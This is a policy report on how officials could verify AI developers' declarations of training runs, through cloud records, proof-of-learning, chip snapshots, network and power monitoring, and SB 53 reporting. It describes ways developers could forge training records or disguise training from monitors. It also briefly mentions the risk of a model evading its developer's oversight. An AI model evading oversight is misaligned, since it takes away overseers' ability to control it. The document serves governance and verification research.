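Many developers rent their chips from companies that record, for billing and maintenance, how many chips each customer had, for how long, and how the chips were connected. If a developer rented 16,000 closely connected chips for 100 days but declared a 66-day run, officials could see the discrepancy from the rental company's records.

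A cloud company's records usually give only an upper limit on the size of a run, because the customer may have left chips idle or used them for something else. Measurements of data traffic between chips would narrow the range. A developer could also divide its work among several cloud companies, so officials would need records from all of them.

Some of the largest developers own their data centres or have close ties to the company that does, so the data centre's records are a less independent check on their declarations. The EU has a further difficulty because about 75 per cent of data centres are outside Europe. Erben and colleagues therefore suggest a voluntary version, in which a developer asks its cloud company for records that support its declaration. Honest developers would have a good reason to ask, but because the check is voluntary, it could be avoided by a developer that had made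 a false declaration.

### Proof-of-learning

A stronger check is to repeat part of the training. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for this, though it was mainly meant to help the owner of a stolen model prove that they had trained it.

During training, the developer regularly saves a copy of the model's weights and records which data it used at each step. An inspector later takes one saved copy, repeats the steps recorded between it and the next copy, and compares the result with the developer's next copy. If the two are close enough, the developer probably did the work it claims for that part of the run.

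The comparison can't be exact, because tiny differences in how chips carry out the same calculation build up. Jia and colleagues measured this on two small image classifiers, each trained for 200 passes over 50,000 images, or 78,000 steps. For the smaller classifier, repeating a single step gave an error of about 0.1 per cent of the distance between two independently trained models. Repeating the whole run from the same starting point, with the same data in the same order, gave an error of about 96 per cent of that distance.

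Inspectors therefore have to check short segments. In these experiments, one saved copy of the model per pass through the data was enough, and many developers already save that often. Repeating a segment takes as much computation as the original training, so inspectors save computation only by repeating a few. The method selects the segments in which the weights changed most, where a forger's errors should be easiest to detect.

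Later researchers produced false training records that passed the check. Some of these forgeries exploited the developer's freedom to choose the starting weights or the data, according to *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023). *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) cites researchers who found "systemic vulnerabilities" in the method and concluded that fixing them would require a better understanding of how training works.

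The original method also assumes that a cheat wants to avoid the cost of training, like a thief who claims to have trained a stolen model. That assumption doesn't suit a notification rule, because a developer or government hiding a run has already paid for the training and might be willing to pay as much again for a convincing false record.

### Snapshots from inside the chips

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, designed a system for catching this more determined cheat. It works in four steps:

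- At random moments, software built into each chip copies the part of the model in its memory. It stores a hash of the copy, a short code that would almost certainly be different if the copy had been different.
- The developer keeps a record of every run, including the data, the settings and saved copies of the whole model.
- Inspectors choose chips at random, check them for tampering and read the stored hashes.
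- For each hash, the developer must supply a training record that leads to the matching snapshot. Inspectors test the record by repeating segments of it on a secure cluster that both sides trust.

A developer that trained a secret model would have to explain any snapshots of it. The developer could not safely replace the model in memory before each snapshot, because it would not know when the next one was due.

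Inspectors need to examine only a small share of the chips. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips similar to the H100 and hides a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP among them. At full speed, the run would need about 3.8 per cent of the chips for 30 days. If each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, about 95 per cent of the chips in the run will have at least one. A chip chosen at random therefore has about a 3.6 per cent chance of holding evidence. With 63 chips, the chance of finding at least one that does is:

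1 − (1 − 0.036)⁶³ ≈ 0.90

Repeating this every month means examining about 770 chips a year. Snapshots from before a run passes the legal limit don't show a violation, so Shavit claims this rate of detection only for runs of at least twice the limit.

To search for such runs anywhere in the world, inspectors would have to examine far more chips. Shavit calculates that they would need to check about 232,000 a year out of 10 million, if each chip were three times as fast as an H100. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. The number of checks rises in proportion to the number of chips, so this 2023 estimate needs regular updating.

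Shavit presents a design but reports no experiment. The chips would need secure logging software that a hostile government couldn't disable without being noticed, and many chips already in use lack the necessary features. Some chips would also have to be exempt because their owners use them for other work, such as climate models, and nobody had a reliable way to distinguish that work from training.

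### Proof-of-training-data

Choi, Shavit and colleagues studied how to detect forged training records. They looked for ways to check every segment of a training run with little computation, so that inspectors would have to repeat only the suspicious segments.

One method uses a hash of the whole data set to determine the model's random starting weights and the order in which it sees the data, so the developer cannot choose either. Changing even one character of the data changes the order completely. This makes it very hard to invent a data set after training that would appear to lead to the finished model.

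The method also uses a habit of language models. Just after training on a piece of text, a model predicts that text slightly better than similar text it has never seen, and the advantage then fades. Inspectors can measure this advantage in the saved copies:

Memorisation = average error on unseen text − error on the declared text

If the developer trained on the text declared for a segment, the copy of the model saved at the end of that segment should show a jump in memorisation of that text. Testing 1 per cent of the text in each segment was enough to reveal the pattern. Choi and colleagues estimate that their new tests take 1.3 per cent of the computation used in the original training, plus the computation needed to repeat any segments.

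They tested this by training a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on about 8.8 billion tokens. They used four Nvidia A40 chips and saved a copy of the model every 1,000 steps over the 18,000-step run. By the usual formula, the run took about 6.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, roughly 5.5 million times less than the 16,000-chip example. They also found the memorisation pattern in existing models of up to a billion parameters, and it was clearer in the larger ones.

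The tests revealed forged records that joined two different runs or contained invented intermediate copies. They could also detect when a developer had trained on less text than it claimed. Secret additions were harder to find, because inspectors can't test for text they don't know about. In the experiments, repeating the affected segment revealed even a 5 per cent addition of a different kind of text, but the method can still miss modest additions confined to a few segments.

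A more serious gap is reinforcement learning, because the method fixes the data and their order before training starts, when much of the data for that stage doesn't yet exist. If a model used 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for pre-training and 3 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning, the proof would leave the reinforcement learning unchecked, though that stage alone is three times the European threshold.

### How many segments to repeat

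Inspectors don't need to repeat most of a run to find widespread false reporting. If a share p of the segments is false and inspectors choose k at random, the chance that they pick at least one false segment is:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If 5 per cent of segments are false, a random sample of 60 has a probability of 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95 per cent, of including at least one of them. The total number of segments hardly affects this probability, but it does affect how much compute the check requires. If the developer divided the 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP run into 1,000 segments, repeating 60 would take 6 per cent of the original compute, or about 126 days on a trusted cluster of 500 similar chips. With 10,000 segments, repeating 60 would take the same cluster about 13 days and, at $2 per chip-hour, cost roughly $300,000.

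Shorter segments mean more saved copies, and each copy of a large model may take up several terabytes. At five terabytes each, 10,000 copies would fill 50 petabytes. Choi and colleagues suggest that the developer could instead keep fewer copies and retrain a chosen segment on its own cluster, saving extra copies as it goes. The inspectors would then check only a small part of that segment themselves.

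Random checks are poor at finding a rare lie. If one segment in 1,000 is false, checking 60 at random gives about a 6 per cent chance of finding it. Inspectors would need to combine random checks with tests that take little compute and cover every segment, such as the memorisation test. They should also choose which segments to check only after the developer has submitted its record, so that the developer can't prepare those segments in advance.

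Several plans for international agreements now include repeating declared work as a check. Three of the eight proposals that *How to Catch a GPU* reviews include it, as does the draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

### Accounting for every chip-hour

Even a perfect record of one training run does not cover what the cluster did the rest of the time. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe "compute accounting" as a way to address this. A data centre lists everything its chips did and lets inspectors check the list. It then tries to show that the chips had too little time left over for a forbidden run.

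In the 16,000-chip example, 100 days amount to 1.6 million chip-days. The declared run uses 1.056 million of them, which leaves 544,000. If inspectors confirm that the chips spent 500,000 of those answering customers' questions, 44,000 remain unaccounted for. At 40 per cent utilisation, these could produce about 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is far below the European threshold but above the 10²⁴ limit in MIRI's draft treaty, so checking compliance with a low limit requires a much more complete account of how the chips were used.

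Inspectors also need to check the computing that serves customers, since a data centre could otherwise label hidden training as customer use. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips could work closely together and send text to customers, but its outside connections could not carry the much larger volumes of data needed to train across many groups. They think this needs only small changes to existing technology, along with physical inspections.

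They think most of their other mechanisms are years from ready, and note that both governments would have to be satisfied that a data centre for repeating work wouldn't leak their secrets. On-site inspectors could replace some of the missing technology. This seems realistic for a treaty that governments badly want, but excessive for enforcing a short domestic notice.

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of evidence. One comes from security features inside the chips, and two come from equipment outside them, namely taps on the network cables and sensors that measure signals such as power use. The other three come from whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence agencies. A full version of any one layer could in principle verify an agreement alone, and several together would make up for each other's faults. But many of the technologies did not yet exist or had not faced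 serious attempts to defeat them. Whistleblowing and interviews need little new equipment, though their value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

### Listening to the network

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for a network-layer device that would sit on every cable between a data centre and the outside world and hash everything that passed through. The inspectors would receive only the hashes, and the operator would keep the original data.

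Later, the inspectors could pick some hashes and ask for the matching data. A secure facility would repeat the computation and check that the declared work produces those outputs from those inputs. If 0.1 per cent of the records were false, inspectors who checked 3,200 at random would have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record, by the same sampling formula.

The device would also remove places in the traffic where an operator could hide messages. It is meant to stop the operator from sending the results of secret work out through the cables. It would not stop the work itself, and guards would still have to make sure that nobody carried the results out or installed another connection.

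Cankaya and colleagues describe a design for data centres with 100,000 chips or more, but have not built it. They estimate that a small team of engineers would need a few months to develop a demonstration device.

### Measuring electricity

Training leaves a pattern in a data centre's power use. About once a second, the chips calculate together, drawing a lot of power, then exchange results, drawing less. Chips that answer customers' questions have no regular rhythm, because requests arrive and finish at different times.

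In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* noted that no published study gave a false-alarm rate for detecting training from power use. In October, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) provided one in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, using simulated power records. When the operator didn't try to hide the training, their method detected at least 96 per cent of training runs from five minutes of data, with false alarms in 1 per cent of observations. That would be about three false alarms a day for one continuously watched meter. The meter could be fairly simple, taking two readings a second.

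They then tested eight ways to disguise training. The most effective hid it in up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations. Over a whole day, the method still detected at least 87 per cent of these runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent per run. In small training experiments, the disguise also increased the compute needed to reach the same prediction error by 93 to 267 per cent. If the percentage increase is the same at larger scale, disguising a run of 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP would take at least another 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

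These figures come from a simulated data centre, and the operator of a real one might find a cheaper way to disguise a training run. Other machines with a similar rhythm can cause false alarms.

Measurements close to a chip give more detail. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, reports that Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, separated training from other work with 97 per cent accuracy by measuring the current to a chip. Accuracy was much lower for some disguises that were new to their software, although an additional test caught most of them.

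In November 2026, Kimpson tried recording the permitted work and raising an alarm whenever the current looked different, rather than teaching software to recognise training. This suits a declaration well because inspectors need to know only what the operator says it is doing and don't have to anticipate every disguise.

The experiment used one Nvidia H200 chip and a language model with 168 million parameters. The declared work was reading prompts, generating text and standing idle. Kimpson hid short episodes of training, lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes, within the text generation. The monitor detected all 188 episodes that counted towards the result, usually within about three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

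That false-alarm rate may not hold during text generation, because the chip was idle for nearly all of the 8.8 hours and generated text for less than half an hour. With so little data, the true rate during text generation could be as high as six an hour. Even one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would mean about 1,800 an hour across 16,000 chips, so inspectors would need some way to combine or filter them.

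The monitor also depends on an accurate recording of the permitted work. If inspectors leave out one kind of work, the monitor may raise an alarm whenever the chip does that work, and the inspectors will soon notice. But if the operator corrupts the recording, the monitor can miss hidden training without any sign of a fault. Kimpson therefore recommends supervising the recording and regularly testing the monitor with known examples of training.

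An alarm shows only that the chip did something undeclared. The work could be a weather forecast, or training that produced no useful model. The inspectors would then have to ask the operator for an explanation, as nuclear safeguards inspectors do when they find an anomaly.

### What has worked on large runs

| Method | What it checks | Largest test |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing compute estimates | Stated size of a run | 23 real models, with no attempt to catch false reports |
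| Proof-of-learning | Whether training produced the saved copies | Small image classifiers |
| Shavit's snapshots | What each chip trained | None |
| Proof-of-training-data | Data used in pre-training | Full tests on a 124-million-parameter model |
| Cankaya and colleagues' network device | Traffic in and out of a data centre | None |
| Power use of a whole data centre | Whether a large training run is under way | Simulation |
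| Current to a chip | Whether work matches the declaration | One chip and a 168-million-parameter model |

Only the comparison of estimates has been used on frontier models, and it has not been tested against a developer determined to lie. No published experiment appears to have tested the technical proofs or the network and power measurements on a frontier training run. A frontier run is much larger than the published experiments, with one model spread over thousands of chips. A data centre that serves many models also has far more kinds of permitted work to record than a single test chip.

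For a domestic duty to notify, the simple methods may be enough. Officials could compare the estimates for every run, ask for cloud records when the estimates differ, and protect employees who report a false declaration. A company that lied would risk a fine, and any of the many people who work on a large run could expose it. A treaty between rival governments can't rely on these methods, because a government could order its companies and cloud providers to keep the same secret.

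### Machines nobody declared

None of these methods can detect a run on undeclared machines, because inspectors can't take snapshots from chips they don't know about or meter a data centre they have never found. Cankaya and colleagues explicitly leave hidden computing power outside the scope of their design.

Governments would have to look for the machines themselves. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators keep a map of large clusters, based on public announcements, reports from owners and chip companies' sales records. Satellite images and electricity data could help fill gaps in the map. Owner reporting, as the United States planned it in 2023, would have missed the 16,000 chips in the example because their combined peak performance is only about a sixth of the US threshold for clusters.

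Scher and Thiergart think tracking chips is more reliable than searching for secret data centres, partly because many smaller sites can work together on one run. In 2023, Shavit counted fewer than two dozen factories in the world that could make chips suitable for efficient training. Inspectors could count the chips as they left the factory and follow each to its owner. But companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips by 2023, and governments may be unable to locate many of them.

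## What a declaration reveals to competitors and rival states

A detailed declaration is easier for officials to check than a brief one, but competitors and foreign intelligence agencies can also learn more from it. Even a two-line notice reveals more than the figures it contains, because outsiders can combine them with what they know about chips and prices.

### Working backwards from a notice

Suppose a developer publishes notice of a 90-day run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A competitor who assumes that each chip achieves 40 per cent of a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second can rearrange the hardware formula to find the number of chips:

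3 × 10²⁶ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 90 × 86,400) ≈ 96,000

If the notice gave only a range of 60 to 180 days, the developer could be using anywhere from about 48,000 to 145,000 chips. A reader could still estimate the budget, because the run takes about 208 million chip-hours regardless of its duration, or roughly $420 million at $2 per chip-hour.

Other items let the competitor work out more:

| Added to the compute figure | What a competitor can estimate |
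|---|---|
| Exact start and end dates | Number of chips, and a likely release date |
| Dates and a cluster size of 80,000 chips | Utilisation of 48 per cent, better than the competitor assumed |
| 50 trillion training tokens, if the run is all pre-training | One trillion active parameters |
| Dates and location | Whether the site's power supply, which should be about 135 megawatts, fits the declared run |

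These estimates depend on the assumed chip speed and utilisation. With chips 2.5 times as fast, the developer would need only about 39,000. If utilisation ranged from 20 to 60 per cent, the cost would be between about $280 million and $830 million. But people who build clusters can probably estimate both figures more closely than that.

A series of notices shows how fast a company's budget is growing. If the company has to report abandoned runs, its competitors may learn which of its projects failed.

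### Commercial harm

Companies may be most reluctant to publish dates, because a competitor could bring its own release forward. Belfield adds that compute and cluster details give competitors an idea of costs and performance, and that good data are an advantage others may not know about. Critics suspect that companies also fear lawsuits, because a fuller description of the data could reveal copied copyrighted material and help its owners sue. Avoiding such lawsuits is a much weaker reason for secrecy than protecting an invention.

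The leading developers that commented on the 2024 US proposal did not object to reporting in principle, while trade groups pressed for stronger secrecy. This suggests that companies care more about who receives the information than about having to report it.

Meta has published the number of chips and training tokens it used for Llama 3.1 405B, while outsiders have to estimate the compute OpenAI used for GPT-5. Few laboratories publish how they split compute between pre-training and reinforcement learning, which would show competitors where a company expects progress to come from. Publishing a run's total compute in advance, with dates, does more harm than publishing it after the model's release, which probably does modest harm because outsiders already estimate that figure for many released models.

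Trade-secret law generally protects information only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A company can normally report information to a regulator in confidence without losing that protection, but publication ends it. The secrecy rules in the American Defense Production Act and the EU's AI Act therefore matter to a company as much as what it has to report.

Competition law raises a different problem, because competitors who privately exchange release dates and costs could use them to avoid competing. Belfield thinks publishing the information or giving it to a government should raise no such concern. This seems right for confidential reports to a government but less certain for public ones, since companies can also signal their plans to each other in public. Companies have good reasons to compare security practices, and Belfield suggests they share only what is necessary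 or go through a third party.

### Why states avoid being watched

Governments also have reason to withhold details that an enemy could use in a war. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this risk is the main obstacle to limiting weapons. A state could prove its compliance by letting inspectors go anywhere, but those inspectors would also see things that could help their own government attack. In their view, fear of cheating therefore can't be the whole explanation for why arms control is rare.

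Their model has two states. State B can secretly invest in new weapons, and state A rewards it for not doing so. In each round, the investment succeeds with probability λ, in which case everyone soon knows. If it fails, A's monitoring still detects it with probability τ. Leaving out the discount on future rounds, B keeps to the deal if:

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

The term in brackets is the probability that A finds out. S is what the two sides save by keeping the deal, and A can use this saving to reward B. G is B's gain from having the new weapons, and k is the cost of investing in them. For example, if λ is 0.2, S is 10, G is 40 and k is 2, the condition becomes 2 + 8τ ≥ 6, so monitoring must have at least a 50 per cent chance of detecting a failed investment.

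Monitoring also has an upper limit. As τ rises, A learns more about B's other weaknesses, until A would do better to attack or build up its own forces than to keep the deal. If that happens at τ = 0.7, the two states can agree on any level between 0.5 and 0.7. If it happens at 0.4, no agreement is possible. Without this side effect, the states in the model could always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat.

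Coe and Vaynman test the argument on three periods of rivalry. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces and of the office that ran his personal security. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had reportedly used earlier inspections to contact plotters. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, although Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996.

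Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could easily count in the shipyards. They reached no agreement on aircraft and armies, partly because Britain feared that inspectors would discover how few supplies it had. In the 1980s, the United States and the Soviet Union both rejected "anytime, anywhere" inspections. They agreed to ban intermediate-range missiles after American officials devised a sensor that could show whether a missile leaving a factory was of the banned type without revealing the design of other missiles.

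These cases fit the argument well, though three famous rivalries can't show how often secrecy, rather than politics, has prevented an agreement. The model also applies to written declarations. Coe and Vaynman mention that a rival may draw unintended conclusions from voluntary reports. The competitor did this with the 96,000 chips.

### Does the argument apply to AI?

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, extend the argument to technologies with both civilian and military uses. They studied how easily outsiders can distinguish the military uses of 24 technologies, and how widely armies and the economy use each one. If the military uses are hard to distinguish, inspectors need more access. If the technology is used everywhere, that access exposes more secrets. They place AI, cyber weapons and satellites in a "dead zone" where both problems occur, and expect attempts to control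 military AI to fail.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) accepts this for AI in general but not for superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental tasks. It argues that a project to build superintelligence would need huge data centres that rivals can already see, so confirming that they exist gives away little. A state could also keep its training clusters separate from the computers that run its military AI. This answers the concern about revealing the buildings, but not the concern about revealing what the chips inside are doing. The paper concedes that control would become harder if developers could spread training over many sites or needed much less compute.

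It also argues that monitoring doesn't have to be very good. In its illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state that puts the probability of its rival holding back at p should therefore hold back too if:

10p ≥ 2p + 1 × (1 − p)

This is true whenever p is above one in nine, so even weak evidence of restraint would be enough. But that threshold assumes that winning the race alone is worth only 2. If it were worth 9, p would have to be at least one half, and if it were worth more than 10, each state would race whatever the other did. Governments that expect to control superintelligence will probably value winning alone more highly than those that expect to lose control of it.

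A duty to notify is also easier to enforce than a ban on military AI, because officials need to know a run's size but not its purpose. To limit exposure further, Baker and colleagues suggest treating declarations of how a company uses its compute as highly sensitive, because in their scheme these include model weights, data and code, which a rival could use directly. Declarations of who owns large clusters are less sensitive. An enemy could use them to choose targets, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were despite the same risk.

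That precedent is only partly reassuring, since both countries could have retaliated with nuclear weapons after an attack on those bases. A state might not risk nuclear war by retaliating for an attack on a data centre. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. A short notice of a run falls between Baker and colleagues' two categories because it contains no weights or code but shows what a particular cluster is doing and when.

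Governments also have reason to suspect each other's motives for asking about training runs. In July 2026 Jeannette Chu, a former American export control official in Beijing, defended AI talks with China as a way to learn where the country was heading, what its vulnerabilities were and how to exploit them (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). A Chinese official who read her remarks would have a good argument for keeping any notice vague.

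### What a run shows about intentions

A notice gives little evidence of what the model is for, which is what a rival government most wants to know. A run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP could produce a model for office workers, military planners or both. Nuclear inspectors have a similar difficulty. According to Vaynman and Volpe, the CIA concluded in 1957 that a country with a fairly large civilian nuclear programme would need relatively little further investment to start making weapons.

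Nuclear inspectors check for military use by tracking uranium and plutonium, which a bomb needs and nobody can copy. This approach works less well for AI models, because a developer can copy a finished model and adapt it for military use with far less compute than the original run. Even an honest notice can't rule out military use, since the developer's government may decide on it only after the run is over.

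Some details in a declaration would suggest a military purpose, such as a cluster owned by the defence ministry or a data set full of weapons designs. Their absence would be weak evidence of a civilian purpose, because the developer could add military data in post-training, and a general-purpose model built for paying customers may also be the best one available to the army.

Vaynman and Volpe therefore suggest that states agree on how to use AI instead of limiting who has it, although other states could then respond to misuse only after it had caused damage. In a later essay, they propose that leading states and companies agree on standards, such as separate hardware or watermarks, that would make military systems recognisable. Such standards could help identify military systems in use, but only a hardware standard would be likely to reveal a military purpose during training.

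### Whether notice calms a rival

No governments are known to exchange notices of training runs, so the debate about the effects of such notices relies on theory and on comparisons with nuclear weapons. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Kreps argues that the main danger is a long period when states are unsure how far their rivals have got, and that a faster and more open race could therefore be safer than a slow and secret one. Brundage thinks the speed itself is dangerous because competitors neglect safety. He also warns that a state may feel it must strike first if a rival seems close to neutralising its nuclear deterrent.

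Both could be right about notices. News of a modest run would calm a government that had feared a larger one, while a government that learned of a run three times the size of its own might speed up. Mueller, in the same collection, points out that leaders act on what they believe about AI, whether or not it is true. Mueller also lists reassurance and concealment among the ways to avoid an attack, and a notice that gives a location helps to reassure but makes concealment harder.

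Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects. Under this arrangement, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a state has a reason not to try to dominate the world through AI, because it can expect its rivals to disable the project. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) makes openness part of the plan, because rivals that can see each other's projects are less likely to attack the wrong one. The paper's clearest trigger for sabotage is fully autonomous AI research, in which a huge number of AI systems design their successors.

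A notice of a training run would not show whether a state had crossed that line, because much of the compute for automated research would go into running existing models, which current thresholds don't count. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues more broadly that chips, data centres and compute are unreliable signs of progress. DeepSeek's R1 surprised American officials because better methods had made up for a smaller budget. Conversely, the United States could see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service and mistake this for a race to superintelligence. The article also warns that a state could use monitoring to steal a rival's methods.

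Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor information and sudden breakthroughs make any race dangerous, with or without their plan. They expect automated research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. But the extra time doesn't remove the risk of a mistaken attack. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* argues that the triggers are unclear and impossible to monitor, and that sabotage probably couldn't stop a determined project. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that the threat works only if the key decision-makers on both sides already believe in it.

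The end date in a notice is especially useful to a government considering an attack. Once training ends, the developer can copy the model to other sites, so a rival that wants to stop it must act before then. *Superpowers and AGI*, a 2026 report by Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, includes strikes on Chinese data centres among its options. According to the Chinese-language news site 华侨网 (2026), Stokes said American agencies should start working out what intelligence would justify such action. The arms analyst William Hartung called it extremely reckless to attack data centres over how China might one day use them.

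Two proposals from RAND, an American research institute, would make a rival's progress less frightening. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, favours mutual restraint, assurance and resilience over threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also emphasise resilience. Notices would then be safer, because a state that could cope with falling behind for a while would have less reason to attack when it learned of a large run.

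### Ways to reveal less

| Remedy | What outsiders still learn | Cost in usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse band, such as 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP | 32,000 to 320,000 chips for a 90-day run | Officials can't compare the compute closely with chips or power |
| Delayed publication | Everything, but only after the delay | No early warning for the public or other states |
| Trusted recipient | Nothing, unless there is a leak | Others must rely on the recipient's word |
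| Sealed commitment | That the developer filed something | No warning, only later proof of what it wrote |
| Cryptographic proof | The answer to an agreed question | Long development, and no answers to other questions |

Reporting compute in a wide band hides the actual figure only if the developer also blurs every related item. If the notice gives the exact dates and location, a rival can estimate the site's power supply from satellite images and then calculate the compute used. A supply of 135 megawatts at 1.4 kilowatts per chip would mean about 96,000 chips, which would perform about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days.

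Delayed publication suits a domestic rule, because the government can receive the exact figures immediately and publish them some months after the model's release. Competitors then learn little they couldn't have estimated. Between rival states, a delay defeats much of the purpose of a declaration, because a government can't be reassured about a training run it learns of only after the run has ended.

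For a company, the obvious party to trust with a declaration is its home government. Two rival states would need a third party that neither could control or infiltrate, and Iraq's experience with UN inspectors shows how hard that is to find. Even West Germany worried in 1967 that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspectors for industrial espionage. But it also thought inspections would show the Soviet Union that it was not secretly building a bomb, which would reduce the Soviet incentive to attack.

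A developer can make a sealed commitment by writing a full notice before the run but publishing only its hash. When it later reveals the notice, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the text is unchanged. The developer must add a long random number to the notice before hashing it. Otherwise, a rival could hash every plausible notice and look for a match. With 90 possible compute figures, 365 start dates and 180 durations, there are only about 5.9 million combinations, and an ordinary computer could try them all quickly. The developer could also publish hashes of several different notices and reveal only the most convenient one, so the rules should require it to reveal them all.

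Cryptographic proofs could in principle show that a run stayed below a limit without revealing its size. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes secure hardware that could confirm a run's compute, data volume and parameter count to chosen states only. The hardware could not be used to verify runs in data centres that lack it. Scher and Thiergart expect the more effective methods of this kind to take at least two years to develop, and warn that strong enough security may be hard to achieve.

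Developing the tools together is also risky. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) points out that each side might learn about weaknesses in the other's hardware, or hide a backdoor that would let it fake compliance later.

Until such proofs work, rival governments could exchange lists of large clusters and their owners without saying which cluster each run would use. For each run, they could add a broad compute range and a sealed copy of the full notice. Neither side could check the range until the other unsealed its notice, but both would have some warning, and a false notice would be on record.

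## Laws and bills that report on developers and models, 2024 to 2026

California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws on advanced AI since the federal reporting rule lapsed, and none of them requires a developer to give notice of a training run. Developers must instead publish their safety policies, describe each new model when they release it, and tell the state about serious incidents. The main bills before Congress in December 2026 take a similar approach, though some would also let the government block a release. China and South Korea don't require developers to report most training either.

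### A vetoed bill with duties before training

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, but the bill did not become law. It would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a computing cost above $100 million. Before starting to train such a model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, make sure it could be shut down completely, and write a safety and security protocol. The developer would also have had to publish the protocol, without the sensitive parts, and send a copy to the state's Attorney General.

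Under SB 1047, the Attorney General would probably have learned from a new protocol that a developer was about to train a model above the threshold, though the bill didn't ask for the date or size of the run. The bill would also have required operators of computing clusters to identify customers who rented enough computing power for such a run. Officials could have used those records to look for developers that hadn't sent a protocol.

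Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. This is a fair criticism of any compute threshold, including the 10²⁶ operations also used in SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later.

SB 1047 had been controversial partly because it would have let the Attorney General sue developers over serious harm. In July 2025 the Carnegie Endowment observed that later state bills focused more on transparency and less on liability. SB 53 also dropped SB 1047's pre-training duties, although these would have added little burden for a company that already had a safety policy.

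### What California requires now

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Some of its duties apply to every developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Others apply only to "large frontier developers", which also have annual revenue above $500 million, including their affiliates' revenue.

| Document | Who must produce it | When | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large developers | Reviewed every year, with major changes explained within 30 days | The public |
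| Model report | All covered developers; large ones add their risk assessments | Before or at the release of a new or substantially modified model | The public |
| Summary of risks from internal use | Large developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | California's Office of Emergency Services, in confidence |
| Report of a critical safety incident | All covered developers | Within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police in the 24-hour case |

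Starting a training run triggers none of these requirements. A company with a framework can begin its next run without telling anyone, and may not have to describe the new model publicly until release.

The summaries of internal use can reach the state earlier. They cover catastrophic risks from a company's own use of its models, including the risk that a model evades the company's oversight. A risk is catastrophic if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The summaries don't have to give a model's compute or mention the next planned run. The three-month interval is a default, and a company can choose another reasonable schedule if it informs the office in writing.

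### The first year of SB 53

In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain the reasoning behind the law. Companies know the most about the technology, so the state trusts them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them. Public bodies then check the companies' claims, and legislators use the evidence to help decide what to do next. A year after the law passed, Ziosi and colleagues still want California to develop independent evaluation, ensure it gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

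There is little public evidence so far on how good the reports are. The Office of Emergency Services does not have to publish its first anonymised summary of incidents until 2027, and the internal-use summaries are confidential.

California did more to support verification in September 2026, when Newsom signed two further laws. They set up systems for certifying independent AI evaluators and registering AI auditors, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). But SB 53 doesn't require an audit, so a developer can comply with it without hiring an evaluator or auditor.

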